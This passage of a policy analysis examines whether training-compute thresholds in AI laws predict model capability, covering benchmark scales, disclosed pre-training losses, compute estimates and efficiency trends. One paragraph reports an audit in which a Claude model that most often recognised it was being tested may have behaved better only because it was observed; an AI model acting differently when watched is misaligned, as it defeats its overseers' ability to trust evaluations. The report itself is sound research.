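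Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this with a method that resembles the scoring of school examinations. They gave each model *m* a capability *C* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and assumed that

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)),

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If its capability is 0.5 higher and the slope is 2, it scores 73%. A computer then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores together.

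This method can put two models on the same scale even if they never took the same test. Suppose an old model took only an easy test, a new model took only a hard one, and a third model took both. The third model's results show how much the two tests differ in difficulty, and so how far apart the other two models are. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

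The research group Epoch AI, where three of the paper's five authors work, applies the method to new results in its *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which uses a different numerical scale. On the paper's scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65.

The capability index is calculated without using compute or release date, so any correlation between the index and compute is not built into the method. The scores also agree fairly well with an independent measure, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete. They explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of that length.

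The main weakness is the assumption that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall score predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images. An overall score may therefore be a poor guide for a law concerned with a few particular skills.

### What the companies disclosed in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pre-training loss of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. He proposed that developers agree not to pass certain levels of loss until they could understand and monitor their models better. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published the same measure for Claude. The two sets of figures are the best recent data on the second step of Heim and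 Koessler's argument, from loss to capability.

The figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of Kaplan's article. The scores use Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which adds internal benchmarks to public ones.

| Developer | Model | Pre-training loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
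| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic | Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

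Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*), so it only makes sense to compare losses within a company.

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pre-training loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. The difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pre-training and so does not affect that loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A limit on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

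GPT-4.5 also fits poorly with a correlation between training compute and capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, describes it as the one larger model from 2023 to late 2025, when nearly all of OpenAI's progress came after pre-training. GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 on Ho and colleagues' scale, while o3-mini, which OpenAI offered as a small model, scored 2.29.

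The relationship between loss and capability has also changed. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. According to 机器之心, METR saw no comparable acceleration in the capability index.

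Neither company listed a compute total alongside each model's loss and score, so anyone plotting compute against capability for the leading models still has to estimate the compute.

### A strong correlation can be weak near the line

A correlation across all models can be close to perfect while compute says almost nothing about the models on either side of a threshold. Suppose these eight models exist:

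| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10^22 | 20 |
| B | 10^23 | 35 |
| C | 10^24 | 50 |
| D | 10^25 | 65 |
| E | 5 × 10^25 | 80 |
| F | 8 × 10^25 | 74 |
| G | 1.25 × 10^26 | 80 |
| H | 2 × 10^26 | 78 |

A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that there is no straight-line relationship. The coefficient between the logarithm of compute and the score is 0.99 across all eight models, but 0 across the four nearest the 10^26 line (E to H). If a score of 79 or more made a model dangerous, one of the two models just below the line and one of the two just above it would be dangerous, so the threshold would do no better than chance at identifying the dangerous models among these four.

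The 0.99 correlation comes mostly from the difference between very small and very large models. A model trained with 10^26 operations will usually be more capable than one trained with 10^22, but legislatures are not choosing between those two thresholds.

Models E to H differ in compute by only a factor of four, and ordinary differences in data and method can easily hide the effect of a difference that small, so the weak correlation near the threshold doesn't prove that extra compute has stopped helping. A regulator needs to know how much capability varies among models with about the same compute. If it varies as much as a tenfold change in compute would explain, the threshold will do a poor job of separating more capable models from less capable ones within a factor of ten of it, even if the overall correlation is strong.

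The companies' loss figures show the same pattern. Lower loss is better, so a close relationship between loss and score would have a correlation coefficient near −1. The coefficient for the five OpenAI models in the table is −0.88, but without GPT-6.2 Astra it is 0.08, which is practically no relationship. Four models are a very small sample, but nearly all of the apparent correlation comes from Astra, which is much newer than the others.

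The Claude figures fit the theory better. 机器之心 gives both loss and score for ten Claude models, and the correlation between the two is −0.98. Among the seven models from 2026 it is still −0.95, although their losses span a narrow range. So loss can track capability closely within one company over a few months. But this relationship broke down when a company changed its methods, as OpenAI did with o1, and a threshold has to work for companies with different methods.

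### Release date drives both

Later models generally use more compute, but they also benefit from better data, better training methods and more reinforcement learning. A plot of compute against capability doesn't separate these effects, so it makes the effect of compute look larger than it is.

Training compute has grown about fourfold a year, according to Heim and Koessler, and Ho and colleagues found that the leading models gained about 0.55 capability units a year. A fourfold increase is 0.6 of a tenfold one on a logarithmic scale, so dividing 0.55 by 0.6 gives roughly 0.9 units for every tenfold increase in compute. That is nearly the whole gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. However, the calculation only compares two quantities that rose together, so it would give the same result whether compute caused all of the gain, half of it or none.

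A few comparisons show that a model's release date matters by itself. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, scored 1.66, slightly above the original GPT-4 of March 2023. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same pre-training loss as Claude 3.5 Sonnet but scored about ten points higher on Anthropic's index.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) treated compute and release date as alternative predictors. They tested six ways of forecasting scores on benchmarks for agents, which carry out tasks with tools, and checked each method against past results. For their headline forecasts, they used a model's release date to predict how people would rate it against other models, then used that rating to predict its benchmark score. Forecasters can therefore make useful predictions from release dates without compute figures,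 though this doesn't show that compute is unimportant, because release date is partly a proxy for it.

The relationship between training compute and capability also varies by developer. In a 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist split the Epoch index by developer and found that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in the second half of 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that both increases came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, an OpenAI model and a Claude model from early 2025 with the same pre-training compute might have had quite different abilities. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the speed-up also depends on the measure, since it did not appear in an index based on WeirdML V2, a programming test that allows a model only five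 attempts and no outside tools.

Researchers could separate the effect of compute on capability from that of release date by comparing models released within the same few months, or by estimating both effects together. Either approach needs models that break the usual pattern of newer models using more compute. Developers make plenty of new models with little compute, but hardly any old models used 10^26 operations, so the estimate depends heavily on the new, low-compute models.

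Whether compute causes capability matters little to a legislature, because a proxy only has to predict capability. But a statute applies the same compute threshold to models from 2024 and 2028. If date accounts for much of the correlation, a threshold that sorts models well in one year may sort them badly in another, because training efficiency changes over time.

### General ability is not dangerous ability

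These scores all measure general ability. The Epoch index combines results on mathematics, science questions, programming and much else, while the laws target a few severe harms. Heim and Koessler themselves called compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for large-scale risk.

General capability is probably a close guide to some dangerous capabilities. A model that is good at programming, for example, has many of the skills needed to find flaws in software. But Ho and colleagues' programming and image results showed that two models with the same overall score can differ a good deal in a particular skill. A developer can also remove dangerous material from a model's training data, which might leave the general score almost unchanged. Only direct tests of dangerous capabilities can show how often the general score is misleading in these ways.

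Risk also depends on how a model tends to behave, and more pre-training may improve that behaviour. Anthropic ran an automated audit of four Claude models that went through post-training together, and scored how often they behaved in ways their developers did not want (lower is better). According to 机器之心, the score fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, which had the smallest pre-trained base, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, which had the largest. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most signs of recognising that it was in a test, so it may simply have behaved better because it was being observed. If the pattern is real, models can become less prone to misbehave as they grow larger and more capable. A more capable model may still do more damage on the rare occasions when it does misbehave.

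Biological models are the clearest case where the general relationship may not hold. A model trained on DNA or protein sequences predicts biological molecules but can't answer science questions or repair software. It therefore has no score on the Epoch index, and a correlation calculated from language models can't be used to estimate one. Its training compute may well predict how accurately it models proteins, but that would be a separate relationship that needs its own data. Heim and Koessler acknowledged that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks, and expected laws outside the regulation of general-purpose AI to address part of the problem. To judge whether the revoked federal order's separate threshold of 10^23 operations was sensible, one would need to test how much biological models above and below it add to a trained biologist's work.

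### Compute figures are often guesses

Most leading developers keep their training compute totals secret. Outsiders estimate them from a model's price, its speed, the number of chips the company owns and details that staff inadvertently reveal. These estimates can be off by several times.

Random errors in compute estimates make compute look like a weaker predictor of capability than it is, mainly among models near the threshold. Suppose these models typically differ from their average in true compute by a factor of two, and the estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two as well. Half of the variation in the estimates is then error, and an ordinary regression will find only half of compute's true effect on capability. Over the whole history of AI, compute varies by many powers of ten, so the same errors would reduce the measured effect by only a few per cent. Poor data may therefore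 explain part of the weak correlation near the threshold.

Other errors make compute look like a better predictor of capability than it is. An analyst who knows that a model is very capable may assume that it took a lot of compute, and a correlation that includes this estimate is partly circular. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump in capability with Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, names a scale-up of training compute as one likely cause. It also reports speculation by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Anthropic might have enlarged or improved its pre-training. This reasoning goes from capability to compute, so an estimate based on it could not test whether compute predicts capability.

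Outsiders had already overestimated the training compute of at least one Claude model. Anthropic contacted the business professor Ethan Mollick about an article and told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Willison (2025) quoted Mollick's correction in March 2025.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that people outside the company generally overestimate how much compute it uses. He said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many took considerably less. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, he also wrote that a 10^26 threshold alone could miss quite capable models.

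Kaplan repeated the disclosure the same day. He wrote that compute was a much poorer guide to a model's capability than pre-training loss, because better methods had produced so much of the recent progress. He thought a developer might in future stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single training run, though it would still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments, generating synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

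McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Anthropic gave an upper limit for most of its models, without saying which were the exceptions, and gave no total for any of them. It is also unclear whether the figure includes compute used for generating training data, or for a larger model whose answers helped train a smaller one.

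Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of training compute, replied to backslashN that the very largest Claude models may still have used more than 10^26 operations, because "most" allows exceptions. He thought Mythos and the Fable models could have exceeded that figure, and probably Opus 5.5 too, but that several earlier Opus models probably did not. If so, the strongest Claude models of late 2026 are above the American threshold, and the models that McCandlish described as advancing the frontier would be ones that led earlier in the year.

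Nesov did have to correct his own figure for the Opus 4 models, and his correction shows how fragile such estimates are. If a developer uses a fixed number of tokens per parameter, the rule of six operations per parameter per token becomes

compute ≈ 6 × (tokens per parameter) × (parameters)².

Nesov had assumed 650 billion active parameters (those the model uses for any one token) and 120 training tokens per active parameter, which gives 3 × 10^26 operations. After the disclosure he guessed 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 7 × 10^25. Both sets of assumptions seemed reasonable to a well-informed outsider, but the resulting estimates differ by a factor of four and fall on opposite sides of the American threshold. He also cut his forecast for Anthropic's next large pre-training run from 6 × 10^27 operations to 1.5 × 10^27.

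If McCandlish is right, a threshold of 10^26 misses some frontier models. That is direct evidence against using the threshold to identify frontier models, and weaker evidence against using it to identify dangerous ones.

It is also weak evidence about the correlation within a single company. Suppose Anthropic had trained four models with 2, 4, 8 and 30 × 10^25 operations, and their capabilities rose in the same order. Three of the four would fall below 10^26, as McCandlish described, but compute would still rank all four correctly by capability. Compute could misrank them against another company's models if that company needed three times as much compute for the same result. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, but he acknowledges that he doesn't know their compute totals.

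Anthropic is not neutral, because it had been recommending a lower threshold of 10^25 since June and the disclosure supports that position. But McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, and publishing the information helps its competitors. Anthropic also has the actual training records, which outside estimators lack. The claim is probably true, but it is too vague to use in a calculation.

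### What a regulator would need

A regulator would need a total for each model, counted in the way the statute requires. If a developer spends 6 × 10^25 operations on pre-training, 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning and 4 × 10^25 on generating artificial training data, the total without the artificial data is 9 × 10^25, which is below the American threshold of 10^26. The European rules include the artificial data, which brings the total to 1.3 × 10^26. A statement that the model used "less than 10^26" operations would therefore be true only if the artificial data were left out.

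The compute used in reinforcement learning is hard to count. The model produces many attempts at a task, and the developer uses some of them to adjust the model's parameters. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all compute that contributes directly to those adjustments unless there is a clear reason to exclude it. A regulator would still have to decide whether discarded attempts contribute directly.

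Updates cause a similar difficulty. Nesov suspects that both OpenAI and Anthropic continue pre-training existing models and release the results under new names. The compute total for such a model should include the compute used to train its predecessor, or each release will appear to have needed little compute.

The regulator would also need a way to check the total. Erben and colleagues suggest calculating it twice, once from the chips used and once from the model's size and training data, and investigating when the results don't match. They also discuss monitoring large computing clusters to detect undeclared training runs, and protecting employees who report them.

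By verifying one model's training compute, a regulator learns only whether that model is above or below the threshold. To learn how well compute separates models by capability near the threshold, the regulator would need compute totals from several developers for models released at about the same time, and would need to test all the models with equal effort. Kaplan's comparison did not meet the last condition, because Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in the configurations available to the public.

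Even a complete data set would be small. If a regulator gathered data on 20 such models and found a correlation of 0.5 between compute and capability, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.77. Compute could therefore be anything from almost useless to quite good for ranking those models.

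## Trends in training efficiency

A fixed threshold would correspond to a different level of capability in a few years, even if training compute ranked this year's models perfectly by capability. Developers keep improving their model designs, training methods and data, so they need less compute to reach the same capability. Researchers call this a rise in algorithmic efficiency, although better data probably accounts for much of it. Their estimates of the reduction in compute range from less than 2-fold to about 60-fold a year.

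### How researchers measure efficiency

Because researchers can't observe efficiency directly, they infer it from models whose training compute, release date and test scores they know. They fit an equation to these three quantities and use it to estimate how much less compute a later model would need to reach an earlier model's score.

Ho and colleagues did this in 2025 with the capability scores they had calculated from many benchmarks. They assumed that

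capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where ln is the natural logarithm, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they compared models that Meta had trained by the same recipe with different amounts of compute, so better methods could not explain the differences. The average k was 0.168, which means that ten times the compute added about 0.39 capability units. That is less than half of the 0.9 units that the raw trends in capability and compute suggest.

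Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.30 a year. Without better methods, a developer would have needed about six times as much compute to achieve the same gain (0.30 ÷ 0.39 = 0.77 powers of ten). This estimate implies that the compute needed for a given capability falls to about a sixth each year.

The result depends heavily on k. In Meta's Llama 2 family, k was 0.20, which implies a fourfold fall each year. In the Llama 3.1 family, it was 0.12, which implies a twentyfold fall. A lower k implies a faster fall because, if extra compute helps less, better methods must account for more of the progress. Ho and colleagues didn't know why Llama 3.1 differed, and they trusted that result less. Across the three families they studied, the results ranged from no fall to a 50-fold fall each year.

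A simpler method is to choose a score, find the models that set successive records for reaching it with the least compute, and draw a line through them. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours strict limits on AI development, uses this method. Such lines often depend on a handful of models. Anson Ho, a co-author of the 2025 study, gives an extreme case in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that gain were repeated every month for a year, it would compound to 5^12, or about 240 million-fold. The gap more likely reflects a difference between the two companies than a month of progress.

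### How fast the requirement falls

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) give the best-known estimate, which is that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and measured performance by how well each one predicted standard collections of text. Their equation treated each year of progress as if it gave a model more parameters and more data than it had.

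If the halving time stays constant, the compute needed after t months is

C(t) = C0 × 2^(−t/h),

where C0 is the compute that the capability took at first and h is the halving time in months. The requirement falls tenfold after about 3.3 × h months. With a halving time of 8 months, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP takes 10^25 after about 27 months, so in a little over two years it moves from the American threshold to the European one.

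A tenfold fall in the compute needed to reach a capability takes 15 months at one end of the published interval and 48 months at the other. If a developer first reached a capability with 10^26 operations in January 2025, others could reach it with 10^25 in the spring of 2026 or not until the end of 2028. The uncertainty grows with time. After four years, the requirement would be about 10^25 operations with the longest halving time, 1.6 × 10^24 with a halving time of 8 months, and 6 × 10^22 with the shortest.

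Later estimates have widened the range, mostly upwards. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and separated the effect of compute from the effects of release date and developer. Progress shared by all developers cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.5 between the first year of that period and the last nine months, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. Gundlach's estimate in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) is at the low end, and is based on a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible.

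| Estimate | Basis | Yearly fall in compute needed | Months from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Small models, with size and data held fixed | 1.6× | 58 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7× (1.8× to 6.3×) | 28 (15 to 48) |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers, 2022–2025 | about 3.5× | 22 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Leading models, many benchmarks | 6× (1× to 50×) | 15 (7 to never) |
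| Epoch AI | Anson Ho's best guess for all training | 10× (2× to 50×) | 12 (7 to 40) |
| MIRI | Record-setting efficient models, 2023–2025 | 16× or 60×, depending on the average used | 10 or 7 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The competitors in Gundlach's estimate all use the same data, and when he adds an allowance for better data and better use of it, his figure rises from 1.6-fold to about 2.2-fold. The 2024 estimate leaves out reinforcement learning and everything else after pre-training, while MIRI's includes it. The state laws also count that later training, so the estimates that include it are closer to what those laws measure, but they are also the least certain.

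All of them are weakened by how seldom developers publish their compute. In the online discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the post's author agreed that leaving out proprietary models without good compute figures was a flaw, but expected it to make the estimate too low. An equation that depends only on time also assumes that every developer is equally efficient on a given date. According to Anson Ho's essay, the researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could have made the 2024 estimate far too high or too low. With updated data, the interval for that estimate widened to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year.

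Ho still thinks training efficiency probably improves severalfold a year, because different methods and comparisons of individual models give similar rates. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on a broad test of knowledge, which implies that the compute needed for a given score fell two- to fivefold each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar range of two- to sixfold.

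The halving time may also have changed. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change came at about the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models. Developers were also using more compute, so faster growth in capability doesn't prove faster growth in efficiency, but it is a reason to check the 2012–2023 rate before applying it to 2027. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still cites the 8.4-month figure.

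That paper also shows why falling prices are a poor measure of training efficiency. The price of using a model of fixed capability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. Those figures partly reflect cheaper chips, changes in pricing, and extra training that makes models cheaper to run. For openly available models at one fixed score, with chip costs taken out, the price fell only about threefold a year.

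### Gains that appear only at large scale

The formula assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, is the most direct test of this assumption. They trained small models with and without particular improvements and measured how much more compute the models needed without them. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than 10-fold. They estimated from other research that further improvements reduced it by less than another 10-fold, for a total of under 100-fold. The 2024 estimate implied a reduction of about 22,000-fold over roughly a decade.

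Most of the missing gain seems to come from two changes that help more as training runs grow. The larger was the switch from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one step at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest standard of text prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The other change was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to the scale of 2023 models and could account for a reduction in compute of about 3,400-fold, most of it from these two changes.

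Whether training efficiency appears to rise can depend on the baseline model. If developers train ever larger Transformers with the same improved design, their efficiency appears to rise by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. It doesn't rise relative to an ordinary Transformer, because the improved design halves the compute needed at every scale.

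If this is right, the formula becomes less reliable the further it is extrapolated. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that cuts the compute needed fourfold at 10^25 FLOP but only 1.1-fold at 10^20. Such a method could help reduce the compute needed for a capability from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP but would do little to reduce it to 10^21. Developers far below a legal threshold would then catch up more slowly than a constant halving time would imply. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better methods stop helping a developer whose compute has stopped growing.

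Anson Ho points out that the largest experiment by Gundlach and colleagues used only about 10^18 operations, and that they extrapolated their results by several powers of ten. Even the extrapolated curves end well short of 10^25 operations. They also left out reinforcement learning and did no experiments on data.

Data from released models suggest that small models can now achieve the same performance with much less training compute. Among the major developers that Mertens and colleagues studied, the least compute needed for a modest score on a test of knowledge and reasoning fell 50-fold in about two years, from roughly 10^23 operations to less than 3 × 10^21. When they included smaller developers, it fell about 8,000-fold. Better data and training on the output of larger models could explain why small models improved so much when better designs alone reduced the compute they needed so little.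 Nobody has measured whether the compute needed for a capability that now takes 10^26 operations falls in the same way.

Efficiency also rises at different speeds for different skills. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used thousands of models to estimate the best score a developer could expect from a given pre-training budget. On four of six benchmarks, the limits they fitted to earlier models still held well for later ones, but in mathematical reasoning the limit kept rising. A regulator worried about hacking or biological weapons would need the trend for those skills, because an average across benchmarks could be badly wrong for either.

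### Why the same trend supports opposite conclusions

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less investment, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys more performance, so the developers who spend most can do things that nobody could do before.

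Pilz and colleagues measure investment in money, so cheaper chips add to both effects. They report that the computation a dollar buys has doubled about every two years. If the operations needed for a capability also halve every 8 months, the cost of reaching that capability halves every 6 months. A legal threshold is set in operations, so cheaper chips don't bring a model below it, but they let more developers afford to train models near it.

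People who want a lower threshold rely on the access effect. If a model trained with 10^26 operations was dangerous in 2025, a model with the same abilities is still dangerous when training it takes only 10^25, but a threshold of 10^26 no longer covers it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments must lower a threshold once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it. He is discussing a ban on training above the threshold, which is far stricter than any current law. He also expects compute limits to stop working eventually, for example if one consumer graphics chip could train such a model.

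The performance effect can be a reason to raise the threshold. Large developers use the same improvements as everyone else and also add more compute. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used for the leading language models grows about fivefold a year, so a threshold meant to identify frontier models has to rise too. A threshold meant to identify dangerous models may also have to rise if society gets better at coping with what older models can do. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to appear first at the largest developers and spread later, which leaves some time to prepare. For example, a company could use its best model to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. A level of hacking skill that was alarming in 2025 might then no longer be a concern by 2028.

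The two arguments can be put into one formula. Let e be the factor by which efficiency improves each year. Let g be the factor by which the capability that the law is aimed at rises each year, measured by the compute it would take with unchanged methods. Then the right threshold changes each year by a factor of

g ÷ e.

With a halving time of 8 months, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about 2.8-fold a year. If the dangerous level of capability never changes, the threshold should fall at the same rate. If defences improve as fast as efficiency, the threshold should stay where it is. If the law is meant to follow the frontier, the threshold should rise fivefold a year, because frontier models use five times more compute each year. Combined with the 2.8-fold efficiency gain, that growth is equivalent to about 14 times more compute a year at constant efficiency.

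People who agree on the efficiency trend can therefore still disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold, because they disagree about g. For a law about danger, g depends on how well defences are working, and it probably differs between dangers. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may greatly favour attackers. If so, g for biological weapons would stay close to 1 even if companies fix software flaws quickly, and a single threshold couldn't suit both dangers.

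### Capability that a compute count leaves out

The formula also assumes that an operation counted this year is comparable with one counted in 2023. In a 2025 article, Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind explain why this no longer holds. When the EU was drafting the AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of a model's training compute. Developers now use several other methods to add capability, and legal compute totals count some of them more fully than others.

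Distillation has the largest effect on the count. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's capability and took 3% as much compute. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 2 × 10^26 operations and distils it into a small one with 10^25, with little loss of capability. The developer seems to have become 20 times more efficient if only the small model is counted, but it has saved no compute overall. As Anson Ho notes, distillation makes existing capabilities cheaper to reproduce but doesn't let a developer reach new ones with the same compute. It therefore strengthens the access effect.

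Training data written by other models raises the same difficulty. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this data with GPT-4o, a stronger model, took about a quarter of the pre-training budget. The EU counts the compute used to generate such data, which the revoked American order left out. Developers also use models to filter and improve data and to build practice environments, and a simple compute count may miss that work.

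The legal totals include reinforcement learning, but each operation of it can add far more capability than an operation of pre-training. In one experiment, DeepSeek raised a base model's score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71% with reinforcement learning that used about a fifth of the model's pre-training compute. The legal totals also leave out the compute used for reward models, which are separate models that grade the answers during this stage. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch's capability index, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5. McCandlish's disclosure about Anthropic's 2026 models is consistent with the same shift toward post-training.

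Longer reasoning and tools such as web search make a model more capable, although the computation happens at the time of use and isn't part of training. According to one estimate in Ho's essay, the move to early reasoning models was equivalent to about ten times as much pre-training compute on some science and mathematics tests. At that rate, a reasoning model trained with 10^25 operations could do as well on those tests as a conventional model trained with 10^26, though the reasoning model would cost more to run.

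Developers who want to stay below a threshold can shift work into compute that the law doesn't count, but capability would increasingly come from outside the counted compute even if nobody tried to avoid the law.

The Epoch and DeepMind writers think that updating the threshold from time to time probably won't be enough, because nobody knows how much capability each of the newer methods adds or how they interact. Updates could work if the only change were more efficient pre-training. Still, the writers expect the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing where developers use the most compute. A small distilled model needs a large one to learn from, and the large one may well be above the threshold. Missing some capable models is therefore a more serious problem for a law that tries to cover every model with a given ability than for one that only needs to identify the developers at the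 frontier.

### What a trend can justify

An efficiency trend is good evidence that a threshold needs regular review. The 2024 estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls 2.7-fold a year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, which equals the gap between the American and European thresholds. California reviews its threshold every year, and at these rates much less frequent review would be unsafe.

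A trend can also support a forecast of how far a threshold will drift, if the forecast gives a range, but it is much weaker support for writing an automatic schedule into law. Suppose a statute halved a threshold of 10^26 every 8 months to track a fixed capability. After four years the threshold would be 1.6 × 10^24. If the true halving time were 14.3 months, that would be about six times too low, and the law would cover many models that lacked the capability. If it were 4.5 months, the threshold would be about 25 times too high.

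The trend can't show that a particular model is dangerous. Mertens and colleagues compared models from the same developers, adjusting for compute and release date. They found that a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. Suppose the trend implies that a typical new model needs 10^25 operations for a capability that once took 10^26. If efficiency varied that much, symmetrically around the typical model, the middle 80% of models would need between 1.6 × 10^24 and 6.4 × 10^25 operations. A model trained with 10^25 operations could therefore be well above or well below that level of capability.

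The formula also requires a value for C0, the compute that first produced the capability in question, which someone has to find by testing models. If nobody has tested whether a model trained with 10^26 operations can help someone make a biological weapon, calculating when a model trained with 10^25 operations will have the same ability doesn't show that either model is dangerous.

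## Capability tests on models above and below the line

To find out whether a model is dangerous, testers have to give it, or people using it, a task that needs the same skills as a real attack and see how far they get. The clearest results so far concern cyberattacks. In July 2026, a model that was probably below the American threshold completed a long simulated attack on a company network by itself.

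### What each kind of test can show

The cheapest tests are sets of written questions about hazardous subjects, such as how to rescue a failed virology experiment. Models already do very well on some of them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites a virology test on which the leading model beat 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in their own specialities. Such a score shows that the model has expert knowledge, but not that anyone could use that knowledge to make a virus.

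Small models can also do well on question sets. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) describes models with 4 to 20 billion parameters, trained further on security material, that matched or beat most leading models on questions about cyber threats. Training a model with 20 billion parameters takes less than 4 × 10^24 FLOP, even on 30 trillion tokens. If answering these questions were dangerous, every general threshold now in law would be too high to cover these models. But in one of the tests the models had to identify the weakness behind a reported software flaw, which falls far short of breaking into a network.

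Agent tests measure what a model can do as well as what it knows. Testers give the model a computer, tools and a goal, such as taking over a simulated network, and software records how far it gets. The result also depends on the tools and the number of attempts, so the same model may pass with one set of tools and fail with another.

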